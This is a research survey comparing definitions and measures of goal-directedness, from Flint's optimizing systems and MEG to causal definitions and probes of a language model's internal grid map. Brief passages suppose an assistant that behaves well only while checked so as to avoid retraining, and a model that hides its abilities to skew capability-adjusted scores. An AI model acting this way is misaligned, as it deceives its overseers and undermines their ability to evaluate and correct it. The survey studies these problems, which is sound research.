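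Another way to handle the cap is to subtract what the system does by default. Alex Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) proposes averaging the amount of optimization over many starting states and measuring how far a particular run departs from that average. If every starting state has the cap on and the water inside, the water stays inside by default, so the measure doesn't count the capped bottle as optimizing for that outcome.

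Filan's other case is harder because it concerns a part of a larger system. Without a working liver, a person couldn't earn money, and it's hard to imagine the liver doing anything else that would make the person much richer. Yet it seems absurd to say that the liver is optimizing the person's bank balance. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, which tends toward a high balance despite many obstacles. But there may be no fact about which part does the optimizing, just as there may be none about whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

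Filan replied that a liver clearly does optimize some things, since it reliably performs various tasks and helps keep the body stable, but Filan doesn't think it optimizes income, which was the question. This seems better than declining to answer, and the liver's response to disturbances could help support it. The liver compensates for a drop in blood sugar by releasing more glucose, but if the person loses their job, it carries on as before while the person looks for another one.

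The choice of disturbances matters. Altair suggests finding an optimizer in the Game of Life by changing some cells at a time and rerunning the board. If changing certain cells destroys the result, the optimizer is located in those cells. Applied to a person earning money, this procedure would wrongly pick out the liver, because destroying it stops the income. Altair recognizes the related problem that an asteroid could also destroy an optimizer, though the absence of asteroids isn't part of the optimizer.

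### Heat, time and one-step solutions

Flint requires the system to be physically closed, which appears to conflict with the laws of physics. Those laws are reversible at the most basic level, so two different complete states can never turn into the same one. When a mouse takes six configurations down to two, the missing 1.6 bits of information about the starting point must go somewhere. *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) looks for ways an agent could produce this convergence without lowering the universe's total entropy, such as releasing waste heat into the environment. Yudkowsky describes the same process for a switch that someone forces to 1 without knowing its earlier setting. The switch loses one bit of entropy, which might leave as a single photon.

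The definition still works if "configuration" refers only to some features of the system, such as the positions of the mouse and the cheese, because the rest of the physical state doesn't converge. Even for those features, the convergence is temporary. If a chamber full of builders is sealed for long enough, its contents become a uniform gas. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or setting a time limit.

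A different objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that the definition needs a process that moves over time from a starting point toward a target, but an optimization problem has no time in it. To minimize (*x* − 3)², a program can work out that the slope is 2(*x* − 3), set this to zero and solve for *x* = 3, without gradually improving an estimate. The program still seems to be an optimizer, and its answer is just as improbable on Yudkowsky's measure as if it had used gradient descent.

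Every program takes time to run, so the computer's state at launch could count as the starting point and the answer in memory as the target, but a program that only prints a stored "3" also gets from launch to that answer. Neither the algebraic program nor the printing one would recover if someone overwrote the 3 with a 7 at the last moment, whereas the gradient program would correct it.

One could also argue that a formula often hides an iterative process, such as the routine a computer uses to find a square root. The commenter answered, convincingly, that the routine is solving a subproblem, so what it converges to is not what the whole program is optimizing. Flint's definition applies to systems that keep correcting their course and leaves out some that solve a problem once and stop. For example, a machine that computed a perfect plan and then carried it out without adjusting it would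 fail the test as soon as something got in its way, but it would pass if it recomputed the plan after each disturbance.

### What an agent might need besides convergence

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint treats agents as a subset of optimizing systems. A robot whose job is to move a ball counts as both, a tree counts only as an optimizing system, and a neural network that recognizes faces counts as neither. Agents are a subset only if an agent has to be effective. The computer that plans heating schedules still has a goal and runs a search after its boiler wire is cut, but the room goes cold from every starting temperature.

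In a review of the essay, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that it never explains what distinguishes agents from other optimizing systems. Kosoy's answer is learning, which lets an agent steer many possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. Suppose someone rewires the mouse's legs so that trying to go left takes it right. A mouse with a fixed policy of heading for the cheese would walk away from it and stay at the wrong end, while a mouse that can learn would discover the change and get to the cheese. This is close to the test of Kenton and colleagues.

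Flint could respond that rewired legs are just another disturbance, and that a mouse that learns is robust along one more dimension. That reply would fit the view that optimization comes in degrees, but it gives no reason to treat learning as special. Kosoy thinks there is a practical reason to, because without the requirement of learning, the risks from optimization would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions from the risks of AI. Kosoy also asks for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, since a tree is not an AI. The square-root program might be one, if it counts as AI.

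Two of Kosoy's other criticisms concern the definition itself. Kosoy argues that the phrase about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system in its basin can't stop it from reaching the target. This is correct if the configuration includes everything the disturbance might change. Kosoy also prefers a utility function to a target set, because outcomes can be better or worse without any of them being final. Flint's example of making money illustrates the problem, since there is no bank balance at which the person has reached the goal.

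*Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page from the research group Dovetail, takes a position between Flint's and Kosoy's. It counts any system with attractors as an optimizer, however simple, but treats agents as the more interesting class. It also acknowledges that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that returning to an attractor is too weak a condition for agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable. In their theory, an organism is goal-directed if it maintains the organization that keeps it viable, which can include compensating for disturbances. It is an agent if it also anticipates possible futures and changes how it interacts with its surroundings in response. For example, an animal compensates when it shivers in the cold, and anticipates when it grows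 a thick coat as the days shorten, before the cold arrives.

Anticipation differs from the learning that Kosoy requires. An animal may grow its winter coat without having learned anything, and a mouse could adjust to rewired legs by trial and error without anticipating the change.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also care about where a system's goals come from. A person sets a thermostat's target temperature, but a cell makes and repairs the parts that keep it alive, and so has norms of its own. They allow that an artificial system could do the same. A heated room and a warm-blooded animal may both return to their usual temperature after every disturbance, so a record of temperatures wouldn't show where their goals come from. An investigator would have to find out what builds and maintains the machinery that controls the temperature.

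## Measures that use a system's internal states

Suppose a mouse turns left at a junction when the cheese is on the right. It may not want cheese, or it may want cheese but be bad at planning routes or mistakenly believe that the cheese is on the left. The definitions covered so far rely on behavior, which often fits all three explanations.

Success can be just as ambiguous. As long as it thinks someone is checking, an assistant that only wants to avoid retraining may work as well as one that wants to help its users. Someone who could read the assistant's beliefs and plans directly could tell which kind it was without having to convince it that nobody was checking. Even people who define goal-directedness by behavior can accept this practical reason to examine internal states.

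A system's internal states help measure its goal-directedness only if the investigator can tell what they represent. Some researchers have worked out mathematical conditions under which such states can be treated as beliefs, and others have trained classifiers to extract information from the internal states of neural networks.

### When a state counts as a belief

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a machine that has a set of internal states and a rule for how inputs change them. An interpretation of the machine consists of a model of how the inputs depend on some hidden fact about the world, and a map that gives each internal state a belief about that fact, expressed as a probability for each possibility.

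The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. Let b(h | m) be the belief in possibility *h* that the map gives to state *m*, and let p(s | h) be the model's probability of input *s* if *h* is true. Whenever input *s* can take the machine from state *m* to state *m′*, the following must hold for every *h*:

b(h | m) × p(s | h) = P(s | m) × b(h | m′)

P(s | m) is how probable the input *s* seems in state *m*, calculated by summing b(h | m) × p(s | h) over every possible *h*. The equation is Bayes' rule, with the prior belief taken from the old state and the updated belief from the new one. A more general version lets the hidden fact change over time.

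One example is an imaginary mouse with a counter in its head. The mouse can't see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, but it can sniff repeatedly. Each smell from the right adds one to the counter, and each smell from the left subtracts one. If the model assumes that the smell comes from the correct side 75 percent of the time, a count of *k* corresponds to odds of 3^k to 1 that the cheese is on the right.

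At a count of 0, the mouse's belief that the cheese is on the right is 0.5. After a smell from the right, Bayes' rule gives (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75, the belief the map assigns to a count of 1. The condition also holds when a second smell from the right raises the belief to 0.9, and when a smell from the left then returns it to 0.75.

It also holds for other models of the same counter. The table shows the belief that the cheese is on the right under three of them.

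| Count | Smell correct 75% of the time | Smell correct 60% of the time | Smell correct 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that a machine can have several interpretations, and that its internal dynamics can't show which is correct. Measuring the reliability of a cue, such as a smell, wouldn't settle the matter either, since they deliberately allow beliefs that are consistent but false. They allow these because a system that reasons well in one environment may end up in another where its beliefs are wrong.

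### Trivial and contrived interpretations

Any machine passes the test under a trivial interpretation in which there is nothing to be uncertain about, so every state gets the same belief. We therefore learn nothing about a system just from knowing that it has a consistent interpretation.

Some machines have only trivial interpretations. Suppose a fault occasionally resets the mouse's counter to a random number, so that any count can follow any other, whatever the mouse smells. The condition then forces an interpretation to assign the same belief to every count. The fault's rarity doesn't matter, because the condition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. This is a severe restriction, since neurons and circuits are noisy. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate reasoning, but leave them to future work.

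Excluding trivial interpretations doesn't solve the problem, because the condition places no limits on what a machine does after an input that its beliefs had ruled out. For example, a turnstile unlocks when someone inserts a coin and locks again when someone pushes through. We can interpret the locked state as certainty that a coin will come next, and the unlocked state as certainty that a push will come next. These beliefs update correctly as long as coins and pushes alternate. If someone pushes the locked turnstile, it stays locked, which also meets the condition because the interpretation gave the push zero probability. We can do the same for any deterministic machine by choosing one input for each state and interpreting the state as certainty that this input will come next.

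### Adding goals and actions

Having beliefs isn't enough to make a reasoner an agent, so Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals and actions in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden and the decision maker has to infer it from inputs. Under their definition, a machine and a POMDP together form an agent if the machine's states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about the hidden state, and its output in each state is the best action given that belief.

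Suppose the mouse chooses a side after every sniff, going left if the count is below zero and right otherwise. This rule is optimal if the mouse wants cheese and believes the smell usually comes from the side with the cheese. It is also optimal if the mouse wants to avoid cheese and believes the smell usually comes from the side without it. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same kind of ambiguity in behavior, and knowing every count in the mouse's head doesn't remove it.

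The turnstile also qualifies as an agent if we suppose that it gets a reward for being locked when a coin is coming and unlocked when a push is coming. We can construct a similar reward for any deterministic machine whose output depends on its state, so every such machine forms an agent with some POMDP. McGregor and colleagues proved much the same thing about behavior, and knowing all the internal states does not avoid the problem.

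Biehl and Virgo contrast their approach with that of Orseau and colleagues, who compare how well agent and device descriptions predict behavior. Biehl and Virgo instead check whether an interpretation is consistent with a complete description of the machine's dynamics, and they concede that having such a description is a strong assumption. Comparing predictions can at least count against a contrived description, whereas a consistency check treats the turnstile's beliefs about coins the same as any others, so it needs an additional rule for ranking interpretations.

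This work is also only partly mechanistic. The beliefs correspond to physical states, but the goal exists only in the interpretation, and the machine never observes the rewards. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) hold that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, though the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. Their theorem lets an observer attribute a model of the environment to every successful regulator, but they add that the model "might be trivial".

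### Is a classifier of training methods a measure of goals?

Researchers disagree about how to classify Xu and Rivera's measure. Rajcic and Søgaard treat it as the main example of a mechanistic approach, while Arghal and colleagues list it among behavioral evaluations. Each classification fits part of the work. Xu and Rivera define goal-directedness as a ratio of likelihoods over policies, which depends only on what a system does in each state. They call the definition "agnostic about the agent's internal structure", and most of their tests use policies alone. Only their test on language models uses internal states.

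That test is based on the idea that sparse rewards, which come in only a few situations, favor policies that look far ahead. As a rough equivalent for language models, Xu and Rivera trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and others from their errors on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens. Xu and Rivera then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of training from the models' activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input.

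The classifier also worked on models trained on a different set of math problems. It rated the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token models and then those trained on every token. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy above 70 percent for the last group. These results show that the activations contain information about how the models were trained.

It is much less clear whether this has anything to do with goals. On average, the error on a randomly chosen token equals the mean error over all the tokens, so all the models had the same objective, and those with sparse training got a noisier signal. The classifier may have detected the effects of that noise. Xu and Rivera warn that it may have detected features of their fine-tuning process, and that they had no ground truth to check it against.

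In an experiment with a simulated taxi, Xu and Rivera took more care to keep a classifier from relying on giveaways of the training method. Each program stored an estimated value for each action in each of 500 states, and these values were much smaller in programs trained on sparse rewards. The classifier could have used their size to identify the training method, so Xu and Rivera gave it only the resulting policies. Activations could reveal the training method in a similar way.

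Even without the giveaway, the taxi experiment had mixed results. In one check, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera suggest that the check's definition of incoherence may be at fault, but it is hard to call a taxi driving in circles equally goal-directed in any ordinary sense.

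### Reading a language model's map

Arghal and colleagues studied whether a language model's mistakes in navigating a grid made sense given its internal representation of that grid. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, moved through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It received the whole grid as text, including the walls, its own position and the goal square.

To reconstruct that picture, they recorded activations just before the model began to reason about its move. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict what was in a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. Repeating this for every square produces a map. The probe was correct for about 70 percent of squares overall and 75.7 percent in 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, was correct for 39.1 percent on the same 11-by-11 grids, so the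 activations contain information about the squares that a linear probe can't fully extract.

The probe's maps were blurry, tending to mark several neighboring squares as the goal, and they showed walls poorly. Its top predictions for the positions of the model and the goal were still less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves. The table gives some of the results as percentages. The last column covers only moves that were mistakes on the real grid.

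| Grids | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |
| Few walls | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Mazes without loops | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5 percent of all moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9 percent of the mistakes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. A purely behavioral score would count all of these mistakes against the model.

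The evidence for this is strongest in grids with few walls. Even a wrong map will make some mistakes look sensible by chance, because one or two of the four directions are optimal from most squares. Chance could hardly explain the 88.4 percent there, but it could explain much of the 37.4 percent in mazes without loops.

The real grid also explains the model's moves better than the decoded map does. On average, about 87 percent of the moves are optimal on the real grid. In the smallest grids, 86.6 percent of the moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map were optimal on the real one, so the probe seems to have been wrong about the grid more often than the model was. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from reducing an imprecise map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps explained more of the moves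 than the real grid did. But each extra candidate also gives a move another chance to count as optimal.

They also looked for plans by training another probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. The best version got the first move right 66.5 percent of the time using activations from after the reasoning and 41.5 percent using activations from before it, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The earlier activations did better on the first five moves together, getting all five right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. But random guessing is an easy baseline to beat because paths through a grid often continue in a straight line.

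### Does the model use the map?

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether the model used the information, Arghal and colleagues applied activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They paired 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the model or the goal and required different moves. If one layer holds the map that guides the model, copying that layer's activations from a run on the second grid into a run on the first should change the move.

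Arghal and colleagues copied activations from the network's run on one grid into its run on another. When they did this at a single layer, trying three layers in turn, the move stayed the same in all 456 runs. Copying the activations at every layer always changed the move, but this is weak evidence for an internal map, because replacing everything the network computes about the text of the grid is almost the same as showing it the other grid. Arghal and colleagues think the relevant information is spread across layers, and they leave the causal question open.

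A model can also encode the location of a goal square without aiming to reach it, since a model instructed to avoid the square would need its location just as much. In this experiment, the model's moves provided the evidence that it was aiming for the square, and the probe helped explain the exceptions.

The method is also some way from detecting hidden goals, which was one reason to examine internal states. The researchers chose the labels "agent", "goal", "wall" and "open", and they knew the correct label for every square. An investigator looking for a hidden goal would have no list of labels and no correct answers to train on.

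### Controlling for ability from outside

The capability-adjusted score of Everitt and colleagues distinguishes a lack of ability from a lack of effort without access to a model's activations, so it also works on models whose developers keep the internals private.

In one task, a model had to build two towers of nearly equal height from up to five blocks. The researchers separately measured how many arrangements it could think of, how accurately it calculated the towers' heights and how well it picked the best arrangement. Across the four main tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

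This approach depends on models doing their best on the separate parts. Suppose a random policy scores 0 on a task, a model scores 6, and full use of its abilities would earn 10. Its goal-directedness is 6/10, or 0.6. If the model also holds back on the parts, so that the researchers estimate its best possible score as 7, its measured goal-directedness rises to 6/7, or about 0.86. A model that consistently hides its abilities therefore looks more goal-directed than it is. A probe might reveal the information stored in such a model, though neither study tested this.

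The two methods also control for different causes of error. Everitt and colleagues account for limited skills, such as inaccurate estimates of a block's height. Arghal and colleagues account for mistaken beliefs about a particular situation, which can lead even a skilled system to make errors. Either problem could cause a mouse to get lost.

### One goal, many mechanisms

Rajcic and Søgaard raise two objections to looking for goals inside a system. The first is that very different mechanisms can produce pursuit of the same goal, which philosophers call multiple realizability. One mouse might find cheese by smell, another by remembering a map, and a third by switching between the two. A probe that detects one of these mechanisms may miss the others.

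This is a serious problem for anyone trying to build a universal goal detector. It matters less for Arghal and colleagues, who trained their probes on the same model they were studying. Even within that model, though, maps decoded from activations were 75 percent accurate before the reasoning and only about 60 percent accurate after it, perhaps because the model had shifted from representing the grid to choosing a move.

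The other objection is that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Nothing in its head refers to cheese, and its search leads to cheese because the yellow things around it happen to be cheese.

They are right that an investigator who examined only the mouse's brain could not learn that it was finding cheese. But to predict what the mouse will do in a room with a lemon, the investigator would need to know that it is looking for "something yellow". Similarly, the maze program might be looking for doors or for red things. The environment determines what a search leads to, and the internal state helps determine what the system will do when the environment changes.

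Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who studied the brains of mice performing tasks and found that the mice learned a general task structure and represented their progress through it. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. That counts against strictly requiring a stored goal, but not against examining internal states, since the finding itself concerns an internal representation.

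### A failed search for goals in network weights

To support their argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two groups of randomly generated points, but the groups were in different places in each task. They then tested whether a classifier could use a network's raw weights to identify the task it had learned. Both a linear and a non-linear classifier did no better than chance.

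Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, and that so many mechanisms can serve a goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. They concede that the classifiers' limitations might explain the result instead, but consider this less likely because both kinds of classifier failed.

A simpler possible explanation is that in a linear network with a hidden layer, many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. For example, a connection with weight 2 followed by one with weight 3 multiplies its input by 6, and so do weights of −2 and −3. Across many networks trained on the same task, the individual weights may therefore average out to nearly zero, leaving a linear classifier with little to learn from. A non-linear classifier could in principle learn to multiply the weights, but it might need far more than 1,000 examples.

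Multiplying the layers together would give a single set of weights that describes the boundary the network draws between the groups. If the two tasks call for different boundaries, these weights would show which task the network had learned. The result is a good reason not to expect an off-the-shelf classifier to identify a goal from raw weights, but it is much weaker evidence that the weights lack that information.

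The experiment also provides little evidence about activations, which Arghal and colleagues used. Sorting points into two groups is a very weak example of a goal, since these networks take no actions and have nothing to plan.

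## What each definition says about the same systems

The four main definitions differ most on whether success is enough for a system to count as goal-directed. Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues can score a system that does well in a single setting. Kenton and colleagues also require that the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Flint's requirement falls between these, since the system has to recover when someone moves things around, but the rules of its world stay the same.

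The table applies all four definitions to nine systems. A dagger (†) marks a verdict that a definition's own authors give, sometimes only informally. The other verdicts follow from applying the definition, and many depend on how the observer models the system.

| System | Bayesian test | MEG | Causal definition | Optimizing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | Device, after a long record | Maximum, if its size is a decision | Not an agent † | No |
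| Ball in a valley | Device | High, if its direction is a decision | Not an agent | Yes † |
| Thermostat | Borderline † | High | Not an agent alone, but an agent with its designers † | Yes, with the heater and room |
| Tree | Unclear | High for catching light, if its growth is a decision | Not an agent alone, but perhaps with evolution | Yes, though not an agent † |
| Frozen policy that reaches its goal | Agent | High † | Generally not an agent † | Yes, with its maze |
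| Training process that produced it | Agent, if observed on several tasks | High | Agent † | Yes |
| Go-playing policy network without search | Agent † | High | Not an agent | Yes, with the board and a weaker opponent |
| Human | Agent | High | Agent † | Yes, with their surroundings † |
| Language model agent in a grid | Agent | High | Depends on what counts as its policy | Yes, with the grid, if the grid is easy enough |

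Humans are goal-directed under all four definitions, and so are training processes if the observer treats a process as a system. MEG is high in every row because the table assumes the observer proposes a goal that suits the system. A human would have a MEG close to zero for a goal unrelated to their behavior.

### A rock that fits by accident

Suppose the rock could have been any of eight sizes, and only one of them stops the water completely. To compute MEG for stopping the water, an observer can treat the rock's size as a decision with eight options. The rock has the best size with certainty, and no other policy does as well, so it gets the maximum score of log 8, or about 2.08.

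The score also depends on how finely the observer divides the sizes. With 100 possible sizes and one that fits, the same rock scores 4.61. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that using more or fewer categories can change the result. If the observer assumes the rock could only have had its actual size, there is one option and the score is log 1, or zero. That model is the sensible one because a rock doesn't control its size, but the observer has to choose it before computing the score.

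MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as evidence that a system's performance isn't an accident. But an accident with a one-in-eight chance isn't very surprising. A high score is also weaker evidence when the observer noticed the system because it succeeded, just as a plumber who is called only to blocked pipes sees only the rocks that fit.

Kenton and colleagues expected the Bayesian test to misclassify the rock too, but the result depends on the length of the record. Suppose the only candidate goal is to block the pipe, and the devices are eight equally weighted rules of the form "always have this size". After one look at the rock, the probability of "agent" is 0.8, because the agent model favors the rock's actual size while the device mixture gives each size a probability of only 1/8. If the observer looks again every day and counts each look as new evidence, the probability falls to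 0.42 after ten looks and 0.07 after a hundred, because the agent model always allows for some mistakes and none occur.

Under the causal definition, the rock is not goal-directed because it wouldn't grow to fit a wider pipe. This result doesn't depend on a prior or a list of goals.

MEG can give the same result if the observer's model includes more than one possible pipe width. Suppose there are eight equally likely widths, and each fits a different size of rock. This rock then fits one time in eight, as often as a rock of random size would, so its score falls from 2.08 with a single pipe width to zero.

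The rock isn't an optimizing system either, because if someone pulls it out of the pipe, it doesn't go back. It would be one in a stream whose current carried it to the pipe from wherever someone dropped it.

### Reacting is not the same as adapting

A ball in a valley is a similar case, except that it recovers from disturbances. Flint counts the ball and valley as a weak optimizing system. The Bayesian test should classify the ball as a device, like the falling stone that Orseau and colleagues discuss.

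The ball can get a high MEG score if the observer again supplies decisions that the system doesn't make, this time by treating the ball's direction as a decision. If the ball starts three squares to the left of the lowest point and has three moves to get there, it can succeed only by rolling right every time, so it scores 3 × log 2, the maximum.

To apply the causal definition, suppose the ball rings a bell at the bottom of the slope. To test whether the ball is trying to ring the bell, someone can move the bell halfway up the slope. The ball will still come to rest at the bottom. Kenton and colleagues give the general case, in which X causes Y, Y causes Z, and none of the mechanisms responds to any of the others. Their algorithm correctly finds no agents.

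In the sense of Kenton and colleagues, a system adapts when it gets a new rule because the old one would have different consequences. The ball doesn't adapt in this sense. If someone reshaped the valley, the ball would roll somewhere else, but it would still follow the same rule, which is to roll downhill. Only the input to that rule, the slope, would be different, and the slope is a cause of the ball's motion, not an effect of it.

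The thermostat also reacts without adapting. It follows one fixed rule, which is to turn the heater on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the heater with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat would still turn the machine on when the room is already too cold, so by itself it isn't an agent. If its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent.

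The other definitions give different results for this swap. The room no longer returns to the set temperature, so it stops being an optimizing system with that target. In a simple model where the thermostat chooses between on and off, it always made the better choice before the swap and always makes the worse one afterward. Its MEG score is 0.69 in both cases, because MEG gives minimizers the same score as maximizers. With the signed version that MacDermott and colleagues suggest, the score goes from 0.69 to −0.69.

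Trees are harder to classify. Flint counts a tree as an optimizing system because it keeps growing toward its full size after losing branches or even being cut down to the base of its trunk. The Bayesian test gives no clear answer because, as with the thermostat, "grow toward the light" could be either a simple rule or a simple goal. The tree alone fails the causal test because a shoot would presumably still bend toward light if light stopped feeding the leaves. The tree would be an agent only in the extended sense that applies to the thermostat, since its species might eventually evolve differently.

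Kenton and colleagues call Flint's proposal insightful but object that it doesn't identify which part of an optimizing system is the agent. Flint suggests in *The ground of optimization* that agents may be systems whose targets someone can redirect. Kenton and colleagues reply that this doesn't single out the decisions in a causal graph, because changing almost any variable will change the outcome. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to find agents, though Flint argues that in many systems there is no answer to which part does the optimizing.

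Whether the go example counts as an optimizing system depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The network alone turns a position into a move and doesn't converge on anything, much like the face-recognizing network that Flint excludes. But the network, the board and a weaker opponent together tend toward positions in which the network has won, and if someone moves a stone during the game, the network plays on from the new position.

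If the rules change so that the player with less territory wins, the network still plays to surround more territory, and loses. It therefore isn't an agent under the causal definition, although it's the clearest example Orseau and colleagues give of a reactive system that invites the intentional stance. The description "it wants to win at ordinary go" still predicts its moves very well.

### A frozen policy and the process that trained it

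Like the go network, a program that has learned its way through a maze is a frozen policy. Suppose the maze has ten junctions with two exits each, and only one sequence of turns reaches the goal in time. If the program makes all ten turns correctly, its MEG for reaching the goal is 10 × log 2, or 6.93, which is the maximum.

The Bayesian test does not depend on whether the program can still learn, and it classified the frozen policy that Langosco and colleagues tested in a gridworld as an agent. The program and its maze also form an optimizing system if the program can find its way from wherever someone puts it. Flint similarly notes that a self-driving car can cope with being moved to another street but not with changes to critical parts of its memory.

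Suppose someone then swaps the controls, so that choosing left takes the program right. If the program can't detect or learn the change, it will take the wrong exit at the first junction. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a learned policy generally isn't an agent. Retraining it with the swapped controls would produce a different policy, so they count the training process as the agent instead. They consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

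The training process also does well on the other definitions. For MEG, an observer can treat it as making one decision among the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of turns. If it always produces the set that works, it scores log 1,024, or 6.93, the same as the finished program. Flint counts a computer running gradient descent as an optimizing system, at least when the problem has no misleading local minima, and much of machine learning uses gradient descent. Under the Bayesian test, an observer could move the reward from maze to maze and treat each resulting policy as one output.

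The causal definition takes into account how a system was created. If a plumber cuts a second rock of the same size to block the same kind of pipe, the plumber and that rock together are an agent, because the plumber would have cut a larger rock for a wider pipe. The first rock has no such history. People would say that the first rock fits by accident and the second by design. The causal definition captures this difference, whereas MEG and the Bayesian test give the two rocks the same score.

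When Kenton and colleagues summarized the paper online, one commenter objected that most people think of an agent as a physical thing, not as a system combined with the process of its creation. The combination can count as a physical object if objects can extend through time, but the commenter thought most readers would find this counterintuitive. The commenter also suggested that "consequentialist" might be a better word than "agent", since readers already have their own ideas about what an agent is.

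A more practical problem is that the training process and the program it produces may have different goals. If Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin in their video game during training, the process would probably have produced a program that looked for the coin. The program they actually trained ran past it. An observer who attributed the goal to the training process would wrongly expect the program to go to the coin.

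The two approaches are useful for different things. The training process helps explain why a policy behaves as it does and what would have happened under a different reward. Predicting what the policy will do after training stops requires knowing what the policy itself pursues. A safety researcher would want to know both, and a frozen policy could still be harmful even though it isn't an agent in the causal sense.

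### When a goal stops predicting behavior

A system can also look goal-directed only because of the situations in which it was observed. If those situations change (a distribution shift), its MEG can change too, even if its policy stays the same.

Suppose the program that learned to reach red doors has one choice, between left and right. A door is on one side, and something red is on the same side or the other. The program always goes toward red. In training, the door itself is red, so the two are always together. The table shows how the program's scores change as the door and the red object appear on opposite sides more often.

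| How often the door is on the same side as the red object | MEG for reaching the door | MEG for reaching something red |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

When the door and the red object are on the same side half the time, the goal of reaching the door doesn't help predict what the program will do, while the goal of reaching something red predicts it perfectly. If they were on the same side less than half the time, the score for the door would rise again, because the program would avoid doors more reliably than chance.

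In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues suggested computing MEG under interventions, which should show that the door is a coincidental goal. Nobody appears to have built this extension yet.

Measuring MEG across several tests would require more than running the existing algorithm on each one. Suppose an observer tests the thermostat with a heater and then with a cooling machine. If the observer computes MEG separately for each test and averages the results, the thermostat scores the full 0.69, even though it makes the wrong choice every time in the second test. The observer should instead use the same rationality parameter for both tests. The thermostat then correctly scores zero, because overall it does no better than random choice.

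The observer also has to decide what information the system has. If a label shows whether the machine heats or cools, a thermostat that reads the label and reverses its rule when necessary would score 0.69. Without a label or any other way to detect which it does, every possible policy does equally well on average, so any thermostat would score zero. The causal definition also requires that the system have a way to detect whether the machine heats or cools.

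Even then, the extended measure would not always agree with the causal definition. The red-seeking program scores 0.69 for reaching something red wherever the experimenter puts the red object, although it is frozen and learns nothing. It can see the object, so one rule covers all these situations. An interventional version of MEG would identify the program's goal much more reliably, but the program would still fail the causal test if someone swapped its controls and it had no way to notice.

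### Telling a language model that the world has changed

A language model agent, like the maze program, usually has frozen weights while it works. But its developers can describe a new situation in its prompt, the text it receives before answering, and it may then behave differently. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's four kinds of agents: Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian ones by experience, Popperian ones by planning and Gregorian ones by learning from others. They place language models at the Gregorian level, the highest, because people can teach them in the prompt and they learn a great deal from human writing during training.

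Arghal and colleagues provide some evidence of how well a language model adapts. They rotated, reflected and transposed their grids, and swapped the starting point with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. In another test, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the prompt explained that a key would open it. The model picked up the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17 percent of runs.

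A system that collects keys because of what they do would behave roughly this way, although an ideal agent would not be distracted by a useless key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key. None of these tests changed what the moves do. A test closer to the causal definition would be to tell the model that "left" now moves it right and see whether it reverses its choices.

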